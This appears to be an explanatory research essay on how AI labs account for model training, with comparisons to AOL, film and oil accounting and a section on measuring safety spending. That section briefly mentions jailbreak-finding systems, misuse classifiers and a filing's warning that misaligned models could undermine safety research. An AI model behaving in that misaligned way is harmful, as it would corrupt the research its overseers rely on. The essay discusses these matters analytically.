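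The LessWrong forum post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* explains why growth itself causes the losses. A lab with a 50% gross margin can use half its compute to serve customers, and the revenue also pays for the other half, which it uses for research. If the lab needs three times as much compute next year, and wants to use as much for research this year as it will use to serve customers next year, its research alone would need one and a half times all the compute it has today.

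If growth stops, profit depends on how long each model sells. Suppose the example lab builds one $910 million model every year and keeps renewing its data licence. If each model sells for two years, two are on sale at any time. They bring in $1,200 million a year after serving costs, and the lab makes a profit of $260 million. If each new model replaces the old one after a year, the lab loses $340 million a year. Capitalising would change neither figure, because at constant spending the lab amortises as much as it capitalises.

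So developing successor models is a running cost for a frontier lab, and the argument works only if that cost levels off while models keep selling for long enough. OpenAI did not expect that soon. Smith (2025), citing documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company projected an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028 and meaningful profits by 2030.

### Margins that leave out training

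Labs and analysts also use profit measures that leave out some or all of the cost of building models. One is the compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. OpenAI's 2025 results look very different depending on what is counted. The first row uses a press estimate relayed by Sevilla and colleagues, and the others use the audited accounts:

| OpenAI, 2025 | Costs counted ($ billion) | Margin on revenue of $13.07 billion |
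|---|---|---|
| Running models for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 43% |
| All operating costs | 33.98 | −160% |

The ranking of companies can change too. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had better compute margins than Anthropic on paid accounts, but that Anthropic spent more efficiently on servers overall.

A non-GAAP measure is a profit figure that a company defines for itself by leaving out some costs. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion and a US GAAP operating loss of $0.69 billion. The $2.31 billion difference includes share-based pay but, as far as the reported exclusions show, not the cost of training. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) gives OpenAI an adjusted operating margin of −122% for the first quarter of 2026, so OpenAI's measure cannot exclude much of its research spending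 either.

These definitions are not always public. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* cites the *Journal*'s comment that it was unclear how Anthropic had calculated an earlier adjusted profit.

A listed lab that excluded all training costs from its profit measure would probably conflict with the SEC's rules. Under SEC staff guidance, reproduced in Deloitte's *What Is a Potentially Misleading Non-GAAP Measure?*, a performance measure could mislead if it excludes "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses" that the business needs. Grant Thornton's *CorpFin updates its non-GAAP financial measures guidance* explains that staff judge whether a cost is normal by how it relates to the company's operations, strategy and industry. They treat a cost as recurring even if it comes at irregular intervals.

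Training seems to meet every part of that description. A lab pays for it mostly in cash, does it repeatedly, and loses its customers if it stops. Share-based pay is easier to exclude because it uses no cash. Under US GAAP, a lab has already reported a training run as an operating expense, even if it might call the run an investment. In the Year 2 example with the successor, the lab's margin would be 57% without the cost of building models and −216% with it.

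A lab could instead publish an adjusted profit that spreads training costs over each model's life, as in the tables above. SEC staff might object to this for a different reason, because they also warn against "individually tailored accounting", in which a company replaces the GAAP rules for recording income or costs with its own.

Private companies have more freedom. Regulation G, quoted in Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC’s Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics*, applies to a "registrant" that makes a measure public. A private lab that shows investors a profit before training costs is generally not covered by it, though securities fraud laws still apply.

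### AOL's subscribers

America Online (AOL), which sold internet access, had a similar argument in the 1990s. Each new subscriber cost money to win and then paid fees for months or years, so AOL recorded the cost of winning subscribers as an asset. Most of it went on posting millions of software disks to households and paying computer makers to include the software with their machines. The SEC's *In the Matter of America Online, Inc* (2000) sets out the effect:

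| $ million, year to 30 June | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber costs on the balance sheet at year end | 77 | 314 |
| Reported profit or loss before tax | −21 | 62 |
| Result if AOL had expensed the costs | −98 | −175 |

The $237 million gap in 1996 equals the increase in the asset that year, as with the example lab's weights. AOL had also extended the amortisation period from 12 months to 24 at the start of that financial year, which lowered the yearly charge. By June 1996 the asset was a third of the company's total assets.

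In October 1996 AOL announced that it would write off the whole amount, by then $385 million, about six times its reported profit for the previous year. It was switching from hourly charges to a flat monthly price, so its record of what subscribers had paid under the old prices no longer supported the forecast.

The accounting rule at the time let companies capitalise this kind of advertising only if they had persuasive evidence from past campaigns that it would pay off. The SEC found that AOL could not have had such evidence because its industry was new, its technology and prices were changing, its competitors were getting stronger, and most of its members had joined within the past year. All of this could be true of a frontier lab today. The problem was that nobody could reliably forecast how long AOL's subscribers would stay or what they would pay. The SEC did not find that the subscribers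 were worthless, and AOL had nearly $1.1 billion of revenue in its 1996 financial year.

AOL settled in May 2000 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $3.5 million penalty (Chief Marketer, *AOL Settles With SEC for $3.5 Million*) and agreed to restate its 1995 to 1997 results to treat the costs as expenses (CNNMoney, *AOL settles SEC civil suit*, 2000).

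## Whether models should be on the balance sheet

AOL's accounts show what can go wrong when a young company capitalises a cost based on a forecast. Expensing can mislead too, so AOL's case doesn't settle what AI labs should do. The example lab's Year 1 accounts show a loss of $940 million and no asset for a model that will bring in $1,000 million in each of the next two years. The FASB and the IASB are both reviewing their rules on intangible assets. They could keep the present rules, let companies capitalise more of the intangible assets they create, or keep the balance sheet as it is and ask for more detail in the notes.

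### The case for expensing

If a lab expenses a model, its profit does not depend on forecasts of how long the model will sell or what it will earn, and an auditor can check the whole charge against invoices and payroll records. If the example lab capitalises instead, its weights could appear at anything from zero to $490 million, depending on its contracts and its managers' judgement.

The FASB's original reason for the rule was that research benefits are too uncertain. *Capitalization versus Expensing* (Kothari, Laguerre and Leone, 2000; journal version 2002) tested this using more than 50,000 company-years from 1972 to 1992. It measured how much each company's earnings varied over the next five years, then estimated how much of that variation was associated with research spending and how much with capital spending, after allowing for company size, debt, growth and industry. The association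 with research was about three times as large. The result held when the paper used operating cash flow instead of earnings and when it dropped companies that reported no research.

They declined to recommend a rule because their evidence couldn't show how to weigh uncertainty against usefulness to investors. The measure also counts good surprises. A drug that earns four times what its maker expected adds as much to the variation as an expensive failure, though only the failure would leave a worthless asset on the balance sheet. Later tests found the gap only in industries that do a lot of research relative to their capital spending, as AI labs clearly do.

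Kothari and colleagues also describe an old objection to the FASB's reasoning, that a company's whole research portfolio is less risky than any one project. The FASB rejected this in 1974 because accountants assess projects, not companies. The objection is strongest for a lab's exploratory runs, which are many and small. It is weaker for final runs, because a lab makes few of them and one failure can cost it a large part of the year's budget.

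Short useful lives also weaken the case for capitalising because they leave less cost to spread over later years. Suppose a lab spends steadily, finishes models evenly through the year and expects each to last six months. Only about a quarter of the year's capitalised cost would still be on the balance sheet at the end of December. The lab would have to track costs, estimate lives and test for impairment, but its yearly profit would be the same as if it had expensed everything, unless its spending was growing.

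Managers can also capitalise costs to reach a profit target. Research on companies that capitalise some development costs has found that investors value those costs positively when the company is doing well without them, but are more sceptical when capitalising lifts profit over a target. A lab under pressure to raise profit could lengthen the assumed life of its weights, as AOL did with its subscriber costs.

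### The case for capitalising

A lab trains a model this year to sell it next year, which most people would call an investment. Accounting rules already treat the model as an asset when another company acquires it. If a company buys the example lab, the weights appear on the buyer's balance sheet at $800 million, although they were not on the lab's own. In a survey by the CFA Institute (2025), the professional body for investment analysts, 80% of respondents agreed that this difference makes it hard to compare companies that grow by acquisition with those that grow by their own work.

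Lev and Sougiannis (1996), in *The Capitalization, Amortization, and Value-Relevance of R&D*, provide the best-known evidence for capitalising research. Using US data from 1975 to 1991, they estimated that research kept adding to profit for roughly five to nine years, depending on the industry. They then restated companies' earnings and book values as if the companies had capitalised their research and amortised it over those periods. The restated figures explained share prices and returns better than the published ones.

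This is good evidence that research creates something investors pay for. It is weaker evidence for letting managers capitalise research, because the researchers chose the useful lives and applied them to every company in an industry, so no manager could lengthen one to improve a bad year's results. It also suggests that investors were already valuing research that the companies had expensed, presumably because the accounts disclosed how much they spent. And useful lives of five to nine years are a poor guide to frontier models, since GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months.

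The 1985 rule for software sold to customers made companies capitalise some development costs, so researchers can test capitalisation using managers' own figures. *The Value-Relevance of Intangibles* (Aboody and Lev, 1998) studied 163 software companies over the rule's first ten years. It found that the amounts capitalised each year were positively associated with share returns, and the asset on the balance sheet with share prices. It found no sign that the judgement involved had made reported earnings less reliable. In 1996 the software industry's trade association had nonetheless asked the FASB to abolish the rule. The finding may not carry over to labs, because a 1990s software company usually knew what its program had to do before it wrote most of the code.

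The other argument is that expensing research may encourage executives to cut it, because each dollar cut raises that year's profit by a dollar. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives, in which 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. The questions were hypothetical, but executives have little reason to exaggerate how short-sighted they are.

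*Capitalization vs. Expensing and the Behavior of R&D Expenditures* (Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin, 2022) studies what happened when listed UK companies moved to IFRS in 2005. Before then, they could choose whether to capitalise development costs that met certain conditions. Afterwards, they had to. Companies that switched from expensing to capitalising increased their research spending more than companies that had been capitalising all along. Comparing the two groups guards against changes that affected all UK companies at once, but the companies that switched may have had promising projects and would have spent more under any rule. The comparison also can't show whether the extra spending was worthwhile.

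The accounting treatment has probably had little effect on labs' behaviour so far. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised their research spending several times over while reporting large losses, and investors have kept funding them. Meeting quarterly targets may matter more once a lab goes public.

Even then, capitalising would protect only part of the budget. Suppose the example lab has promised investors a Year 1 loss of no more than $900 million and is heading for $940 million. If it expenses everything, it can keep its promise by cutting $40 million from any run. If it capitalises the final run, cutting that run doesn't improve Year 1 profit, but cutting exploratory runs still does. Denain and Wu estimate that exploratory and other unreleased work makes up roughly 77% to 90% of research compute at the labs they studied, so most of the spending would be as exposed to cuts as before, and managers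 might even cut exploratory runs first.

### What investors have asked for

In the IASB's 2024 surveys, 73% of the investors and other users of accounts who responded said that financial statements give too little information about data, as did 53% of other respondents. But the technology analysts and other users whom the IASB consulted later generally opposed putting more intangible assets on the balance sheet. They wanted to know how much companies spend on AI and data, where the money comes from, how they decide what to capitalise, and what the risks are.

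IASB staff held 22 in-depth interviews with equity analysts, summarised in the IASB's *Exploring user information needs* (2026). Many of the analysts complained that they could not connect research spending to results. To address this, the staff suggested capitalising all development costs. Investors could then see from a completed asset that a project had worked, and from an impairment that it had failed.

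Almost all the analysts who heard the idea disliked it. Many said it would add subjective judgement, make accounts harder to audit and compare, and give managers room for opportunism. Some would not trust the start of amortisation as a sign of success, because managers are optimistic about their own projects. One feared that visible write-offs would look like punishment for failure and discourage sensible risks. The analysts' reluctance is quite strong evidence against the idea, because the IASB staff put the question mainly to those who had trouble linking spending to results, and they had the most to gain from the change.

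One analyst disagreed, citing a company that announced a large write-down of brands it had bought years before. Investors learned from the write-down that the company had neglected the brands, and the share price fell sharply. They could learn this from the accounts only because the brands were on the balance sheet.

Lenders are more cautious still. Credit analysts told the IASB that they care whether a company can repay its debts, and that an asset's recorded amount is irrelevant if nobody would buy it. A lab could license its weights or sell a copy, but if it failed and a lender had to sell them, the model would probably already be out of date.

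The CFA Institute's survey of 800 members points partly the other way, with 60% wanting companies to record intangibles they make themselves under the same tests as those they acquire in a takeover. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the IASB's staff asked about capitalising all development costs, while the CFA Institute's respondents favoured recording only items that a company could separate and sell or that rest on legal rights. A company could separate and sell model weights, but not the know-how from a failed training run. Supporters disagreed on whether to record such assets at cost or at fair value. Better disclosure had much broader support, at more than 80%.

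### Disclosure as an alternative

The argument for disclosure is that the notes can give investors the figures they would need to capitalise for themselves, without letting managers' forecasts into profit. Some of the analysts in the IASB interviews, mostly those covering healthcare, suggested that companies expense everything and add a note showing the result "as-if capitalised". For the example lab, with the successor that it builds in Year 2, the note might read:

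| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs, with related pay and testing | 490 | 1,470 |
| Exploratory runs and other researchers' pay | 420 | 1,260 |
| **Total research expensed** | **910** | **2,730** |
| Weights if capitalised over two years | 490 | 1,715 |
| Reported loss | −940 | −2,160 |
| Loss if capitalised | −450 | −935 |

An investor who thinks models last one year instead of two could recalculate the value of the weights and the capitalised loss. If the standard setter fixed one model life for every lab, the note would also come close to the uniform restatement that Lev and Sougiannis tested. New US rules will soon require companies to split their expenses by type, such as pay and depreciation, but not to separate the costs of final training runs from those of experiments.

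The CFA Institute argues that disclosure should come first because investors and standard setters know too little about unrecorded intangibles to design good rules for recording them. It points out that disclosure also came before recognition for leases, pensions and share-based pay. By that reasoning, disclosure in the notes is a step towards putting models on the balance sheet, though it could also turn out to be all that investors need.

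The main objection to detailed disclosure is secrecy. Competitors could infer from the cost of a final run roughly how large the model is and how much the lab has committed to it. Even technology analysts warned the IASB that detailed disclosure about AI could weaken a company's position. They also doubted that the figures would be comparable, because companies' strategies differ so much and change so fast. Suggested compromises include reporting only the largest programmes, using ranges instead of exact amounts, and requiring detail only when spending passes a set share of revenue. A threshold would not exempt a frontier lab, since its research spending is a very large share of its revenue. Ranges would probably help more. Labs could also publish the figures a year late, when they would be less useful to competitors, but investors would then get them after most of the models' revenue had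 come in.

Voluntary disclosure would not be enough, because companies tend to volunteer only flattering details. For example, Amodei has described the profit on each model using hypothetical numbers, while Anthropic's filing gives no profit for any model.

On this evidence, requiring a note is a better first step than changing the recognition rules. Its weakness is that the split between final and exploratory runs would depend on the lab's own records. An error in that split would mislead readers of the note but would not change reported profit.

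### A rule modelled on films

A standard setter that wanted models on the balance sheet could draw on existing guidance. US GAAP has separate guidance for several industries, including entertainment and extractive activities such as oil and gas (FASB, 2024). Film studios and oil companies both spend heavily before they know whether a project will succeed.

A studio records the cost of making a film as an asset, including a share of production overheads. It then spreads the cost in proportion to revenue. Each year's charge is the remaining cost multiplied by that year's revenue and divided by the total revenue still to come at the start of the year, based on the studio's latest forecast. The studio writes off a project when it abandons the project, and normally also when three years pass without a commitment to production.

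For the example lab, the film rule gives the same $490 million asset as the most favourable software treatment. If revenue is $1,000 million in each of Years 2 and 3, the charge is $245 million a year. The film rule would probably also let the lab include shared compute in the asset, which the software rules exclude as an indirect cost.

The method differs from even amortisation when the forecast changes. Suppose a rival's release during Year 2 cuts the lab's expected Year 3 revenue to $250 million. Year 2 revenue of $1,000 million is now 80% of the $1,250 million expected over the two years, so the lab charges $392 million in Year 2 and $98 million in Year 3. If the cost of serving customers falls in line with revenue, profit is $178 million in Year 2 and $22 million in Year 3. The lab recognises most of the effect of the lower forecast in the year the forecast changes, without an impairment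 test.

The weakness is that a lab would have to forecast a model's revenue from a few years of history, during which prices, rivals and products have all changed. Studios can look at decades of similar films, and most of a film's audience arrives on a fairly predictable schedule, yet their forecasts were generous enough that US standard setters tightened the rule in 2000. The rule now generally limits the forecast to ten years from release and makes studios expense most advertising.

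A lab that sells subscriptions would also have to decide how much revenue each model earns. Streaming services face the same problem, and film accounting rules let them treat a library of titles as one group and spread its costs according to viewing. A lab could use the number of tokens each model processes, which Anthropic does not publish.

### A rule modelled on oil wells

Oil companies in the US can choose between two methods of accounting for exploration costs. Under the "successful efforts" method, a company keeps the cost of an exploratory well on its balance sheet while it finds out whether the well has struck enough oil to be worth producing. If it has, the company charges the cost against profit as it pumps the oil. If the well is dry, the company expenses the cost. It expenses geological surveys straight away. Under the "full cost" method, the company capitalises dry wells too,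 because finding oil inevitably involves drilling some of them. The total asset is subject to a ceiling based on what the company's oil reserves should earn.

The FASB tried to require successful efforts accounting in 1977. Smaller exploration companies objected that their reported profits would fall and that investors would stop funding them. The SEC declined to enforce the change, and companies can still use either method.

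Applied to the example lab, the final run is a well that struck oil. The exploratory runs are harder to place. Suppose that $100 million of the $300 million went on testing methods that the released model uses, and that the lab may count those runs as successful wells. The rest are dry wells or surveys. Under full cost, the lab capitalises all $910 million of its research. In the table, it charges each asset evenly over Years 2 and 3:

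| $ million | Weights at the end of Year 1 | Profit or loss, Year 1 | Profit in each of Years 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense all research | 0 | −940 | 570 |
| Film rule | 490 | −450 | 325 |
| Successful efforts | 590 | −350 | 275 |
| Full cost | 910 | −30 | 115 |

Full cost almost removes the Year 1 loss, and the lab would pass the ceiling test. The $600 million a year it expects after the cost of serving customers is worth about $1,041 million at the test's 10% interest rate. Full cost applies the portfolio argument in full and comes close to Amodei's view of each model as its own company, but it gives investors the least warning if the next model fails.

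Successful efforts accounting suits a frontier lab better than the software rules do because of its timing. Under the software rules, a lab can capitalize a cost only if it had resolved the uncertainty before spending the money, which a frontier lab can seldom show. The oil rule lets a company wait for the result. A lab could hold the cost of a final run as an asset for a few months, keep it there if the model reached customers, and expense it if not. Investors would then see a separate charge for failed runs. A few analysts told the IASB that they lack this information today, because a company that expenses everything reports its successes and failures in the same line.

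The difficulty is deciding which training runs succeeded. In the oil industry, petroleum engineers estimate "proved reserves" under a detailed definition, and many companies hire outside engineers to check the estimates. Nothing comparable exists for models. If a run counted as successful once the lab released the model to customers, managers could release a mediocre model to avoid reporting a failure. A test based on sales in the first few months would be harder to manipulate, but the lab might have to publish its accounts before it had those figures.

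### Where the FASB's review stands

The FASB's staff asked for views on intangible assets in December 2024. Their paper, *Recognition of Intangibles*, noted that many people accept that some companies' market values far exceed their recorded net assets but disagree about whether closing that gap would help investors.

The FASB had received 43 comment letters by May 2025. Its *Accounting for and Disclosure of Intangibles* (2025) reports minimal support for a project on recording intangibles that companies develop themselves. Views on development costs were mixed, and the investors who commented wanted to keep the current recognition rules and get more detail in the notes. In September 2025, FASB members said that any project should target particular kinds of intangible asset instead of rewriting the rules, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Assets Driving AI Economy Vie for US Accounting Board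 Refresh* (2025).

Sources differ on what happened when the Board next discussed the issue, on 13 May 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reports that members voted against adding a research and development project to the agenda. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) says that they made no decisions on intangibles and advised the staff on where to focus further research. Either way, the FASB has no active project that would change the 1974 rule. The staff are still studying the definition of research and development, the scope of the rule, related disclosures, and advertising costs. The Board also began monitoring trends in data infrastructure investment in April 2026.

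### Where the IASB's review stands

The IASB is further along. It chose to begin its review of IAS 38 with two test cases, cloud software and agile software development, which stakeholders had raised most often.

In January 2026 its staff advised against adding AI and data as separate test cases. Most of the difficulties, such as telling development from maintenance or deciding when to start amortisation, also arise with software written in cycles. The staff thought a model's ability to keep learning was similar in substance to the continual improvement of other software. They also doubted they could find a typical set of facts to work from while the technology was changing so fast. They plan to use AI as an example when they test possible solutions.

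Many members of the IASB's advisory groups agreed with the staff's comparison of AI to ordinary software. Some, mainly from Asia and Oceania, argued that AI upgrades itself much faster, which makes it harder to say when an asset is ready for use. The comparison fits most of the companies the staff consulted, which adapt other firms' models and improve them in small steps. It fits a frontier lab less well, because one large training run can account for most of a model's direct cost, and the lab learns only near the end whether the run worked.

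On 19 November 2026, 12 of the IASB's 13 members voted to begin a targeted review of the recognition requirements for intangible assets and work on improving the disclosure requirements. The two pieces of work, described in the IASB's *Intangible Assets* (2026), will run largely in parallel. The IASB will start the recognition review by asking whether parts of the requirements are "not operating as intended". The review could also settle whether the ban on capitalising "training activities" covers model training.

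The IASB has not yet decided whether to propose any change to IAS 38. It will first decide whether it can make some separate improvements to the standard or needs to do more work. Any change would then require published proposals, a comment period and time for companies to prepare, so new international rules on recording intangibles are probably years away.

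## Finding safety spending in the accounts

The example lab spends $50 million on safety testing in Year 1, but its published accounts would not show that figure separately. The testing would be included in a research and development line of more than $900 million if the lab expenses the weights, or in the $490 million asset if it capitalises them. No accounting rule requires a separate line for safety, and the coming US requirement to split expenses by type will not add one.

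### Where each kind of safety work lands

| Safety work | Where the cost goes |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | Research and development, expensed at once |
| Testing before release | Research and development, or the recorded cost of the weights if the lab capitalises them |
| Monitoring a released model | Cost of revenue, or research and development |
| Legal compliance and safety reports | General and administrative expense |
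| Delaying or withholding a model | Nowhere |

Alignment research is work on making models do what their developers intend. Under the 1974 rule, a lab expenses the cost of this research, even if the resulting method improves every later model.

Testing before release includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Under the coming rule for hosted software, a lab must resolve any significant uncertainty before it capitalises costs. Oddly, this gives a lab that treats its tests as a formality a good case for capitalising them, while a lab whose tests could lead to major retraining probably has to expense them.

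A testing tool that a lab uses on one model after another could be a separate asset. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. When it set the goal, the company wrote that "this is a research problem and progress may be hard to predict". An accountant would probably treat that as significant development uncertainty and expense the cost until the company had shown that the system worked.

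Monitoring a released model often means running a second, smaller model, called a classifier, that checks requests and answers for misuse. Because this cost rises with customer use, it fits best in cost of revenue, but a lab that also studies the flagged conversations could put some of it in research. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post, relays Anthropic's results for two versions of its classifiers. An early version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to compute. A later version added only about 1%, and testers found no jailbreak that worked across many cases in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

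The example lab spends $400 million a year on serving customers. The early classifiers would add $95 million to that and cut its gross margin from 60% to 50.5%, while the later ones would add $4 million. A lab that switched to the later ones would report $91 million less safety spending, although its protection had probably improved. So even a perfectly measured safety budget would be a poor guide to how safe a lab's models are.

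Lawyers and policy staff do most compliance work, such as meeting the requirements of California's SB 53, an AI safety law that took effect in 2026 and that Anthropic endorsed (Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The cost of this work appears on the same line of the accounts as finance department and office costs.

Delay can cost more than any of these, but accounts record no charge for sales that a company chose not to make. The example lab's model earns $600 million a year after the cost of serving customers, so a month's delay forgoes about $50 million, as much as the whole testing budget. The lab earns that money later if the model would sell for two years whenever it came out, but loses it if a rival's release will end the model's sales on a fixed date. OpenAI has publicly slowed its development for safety reasons, as Mowshowitz discusses. Its accounts would show the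 chips and staff it paid for in the meantime, but not any lost sales.

### Cutting the testing budget

Suppose the example lab's managers drop the $50 million of testing and release the same model:

| Change from dropping the tests ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, weights expensed | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit, weights capitalised | 0 | +25 | +25 |
| Cash | +50 | 0 | 0 |

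A manager with a Year 1 profit target gains from the cut only if the lab expenses the weights, as OpenAI and Anthropic appear to do. The manager would be tempted to cut alignment research and exploratory runs either way.

This is weak evidence about real decisions. The cut saves $50 million in cash under either treatment, and a lab short of money would care about that first. It also changes a $940 million loss by only 5%, which investors who accepted the loss would hardly notice. Executives in other industries say they would cut research to meet earnings targets, but there is no direct evidence that a lab has cut safety tests for this reason. The pressure to cut tests would probably be strongest at a listed lab close to break-even, where a small saving could turn a loss into a profit. Even there, the month of sales lost to a slow test may matter more to managers than the cost of the test.

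Capitalising can also discourage managers from abandoning a dangerous model. Suppose tests at the end of Year 1 show that the model is dangerous, and the lab decides never to use it. If the lab expensed the weights, its loss stays at $940 million. If it capitalised them, it has to write off $490 million, which raises its loss from $450 million to $940 million. The money was already spent in both cases, but managers who capitalised the weights have to announce a large write-off because they acted on a test result. They could avoid some or all of it by keeping the model for internal use, which may not be the safer choice.

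### Harm that does not happen

The cost of a safety test reduces profit within a few years at most, but if the test prevents an accident, no profit figure shows the benefit.

As with a lawsuit, a company records a loss from an accident only once the accident has happened, the loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount. If the example lab's testing removes a 2% chance of an incident that would cost the lab $5,000 million, it saves $100 million on average, twice what the testing costs. A lab that skips the tests records no liability for the 2% chance, so it reports $50 million more profit over the three years than a lab that runs them. In the 98 cases out of 100 where no incident happens, its accounts never show the risk it took.

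Accounting rules once let companies show some of the benefit of reducing risk. Some companies built up reserves for fires, storms and other uninsured losses that had not yet happened, and could report a smaller charge if they reduced their risk. The FASB ended the practice in 1975 with Statement No. 5, reasoning that a company owes nothing for an accident that has not occurred. Managers had also been able to use the reserves to smooth profit from year to year.

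Insurance could serve the same purpose, because a premium is a yearly cost and a safer lab might pay a lower one. But Anthropic warns in its S-1 that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The lab's accounts also leave out harm to other people unless the lab has to pay for it. Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words on risk, about 30% of the document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus treats each harm as a possible cost to Anthropic. His register, compiled with the charity Oxfam, lists 103 harms and identifies who suffered each one. One entry describes a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. Chakravorti suggests that Anthropic publish a second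 document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to everyone else.

Anthropic has an unusual legal reason to consider it. As a public benefit corporation, the company must under Delaware law balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, and report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

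### What labs have said they spend

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured to date to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment for this. In an opinion piece that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira took the 20% to be for the new team, as many readers did.

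OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned. Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its compute never came close to 20%. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the share at 1–2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. These figures come from insiders who spoke to reporters, but in both reports the team got far less than OpenAI had promised.

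OpenAI never set the terms needed to judge whether it broke its 20% compute promise. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. ConductAtlas, which annotates companies' published policies, says OpenAI also did not specify how the compute would be measured or who would check. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI described the 20% as a commitment to AI safety in general, which would let it count work by other teams.

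The words "to date" also fixed the base while the company was growing fast. Suppose a lab had secured 100 units of compute and set aside 20 of them, 5 a year for four years. If it used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year, it would keep its promise even though the 5 units would fall from 5% of its compute use in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth.

None of this would have appeared in OpenAI's accounts, even if the company had published them. A company's promise about how it will use its own chips, unlike a purchase commitment, creates no obligation to a supplier, so neither the promise nor a failure to keep it appears in the accounts.

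Anthropic has published a narrower but more useful figure. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Research carried out by AI took about 12%. The company tracks how it divides compute partly because compute is among the inputs to AI research that outsiders can most easily verify (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

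Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute that it did not use to serve customers. If all of that went on research and safety's July share held throughout, safety took about $390 million, or 4% of the company's $9.7 billion research expense. Researchers' pay would add to that, and safety work may well use more staff time per dollar of compute than training does. The July share comes from only one week, and a single large training run could change it considerably. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures to shift if labs coordinate to slow development.

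The estimate at least shows that a lab can sort its chip-hours by purpose. The lab could convert those hours into dollars the same way it divides compute costs between research and customers.

The main press reports on Anthropic's S-1 quote no safety budget, and mostly quote passages about safety as a business risk. In passages that Lansing reproduces, Anthropic tells investors that the regulation it supports could raise its compliance costs and slow its growth, and that regulators could use its disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on less transparent rivals. That second risk gives any lab a reason to keep its safety budget private. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, the filing is weak evidence of how much Anthropic spends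 on safety.

### What counts as safety work

Some of the most commercially valuable work in AI began partly as safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including members of their safety teams, developed a way to train models using human judgements of the models' behaviour. This method later made ChatGPT follow instructions well enough to be sold as a product. A lab could reasonably classify this work as safety, product development or both.

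Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that safety research stays inside the company because it has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to shareholders' approval, to a fund for public benefit. The fund is a wholly owned company, so the commitment would probably not reduce Anthropic's profit until the fund gave something away. If the fund paid a university for alignment research, the accounts would probably show a donation, but the same research by Anthropic's own staff would be included in a $9.7 billion line.

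The overlap makes relabelling easy. The example lab's $50 million of testing is 5% of its $910 million of research spending. If it also counted $100 million of work on making the model follow instructions, its safety share would rise to 16% without any change in its staff's work or its profit.

Two proposals published in November 2026 try to separate capabilities work strictly from other work, so that governments or the labs themselves could limit work that makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would class any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In their example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose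 of pacing?*, would also rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities work than the reverse, because labs would reframe their projects to get around a looser rule.

Under a strict definition, a lab whose best safety research also improves its products would report almost no safety spending, and could raise its figure by switching to safety work with no other use. The strict figure is still better for following one lab over time because it is harder to inflate. Publishing a broad figure beside it would show how much spending falls between the two definitions.

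Dean and Larsen propose that labs describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of the projects they class as non-capabilities work. They want the breakdown to eventually appear in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries legal liability. They still list misclassification as a remaining risk and note that it can happen without deliberate deception. They think strong checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than all the compute Anthropic classes as safety work.

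Even if a company classified its safety spending correctly, its accounts would not show whether the work succeeded. Anthropic says in its S-1 that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that research. As models take over more of this work, its cost will move from researchers' pay to compute, which makes it harder to compare spending between years.

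### Pollution control

Accountants and statisticians have had decades to work on similar problems with the cost of preventing pollution from factories. Under US rules, a company usually expenses the cost of cleaning up pollution. It may capitalise the cost of preventing future pollution if the work also leaves the property better than it was when the company built or bought it. In an example from the FASB's Emerging Issues Task Force, the owner of an oil tanker expenses the cost of cleaning up a spill but capitalises the cost of reinforcing the hull.

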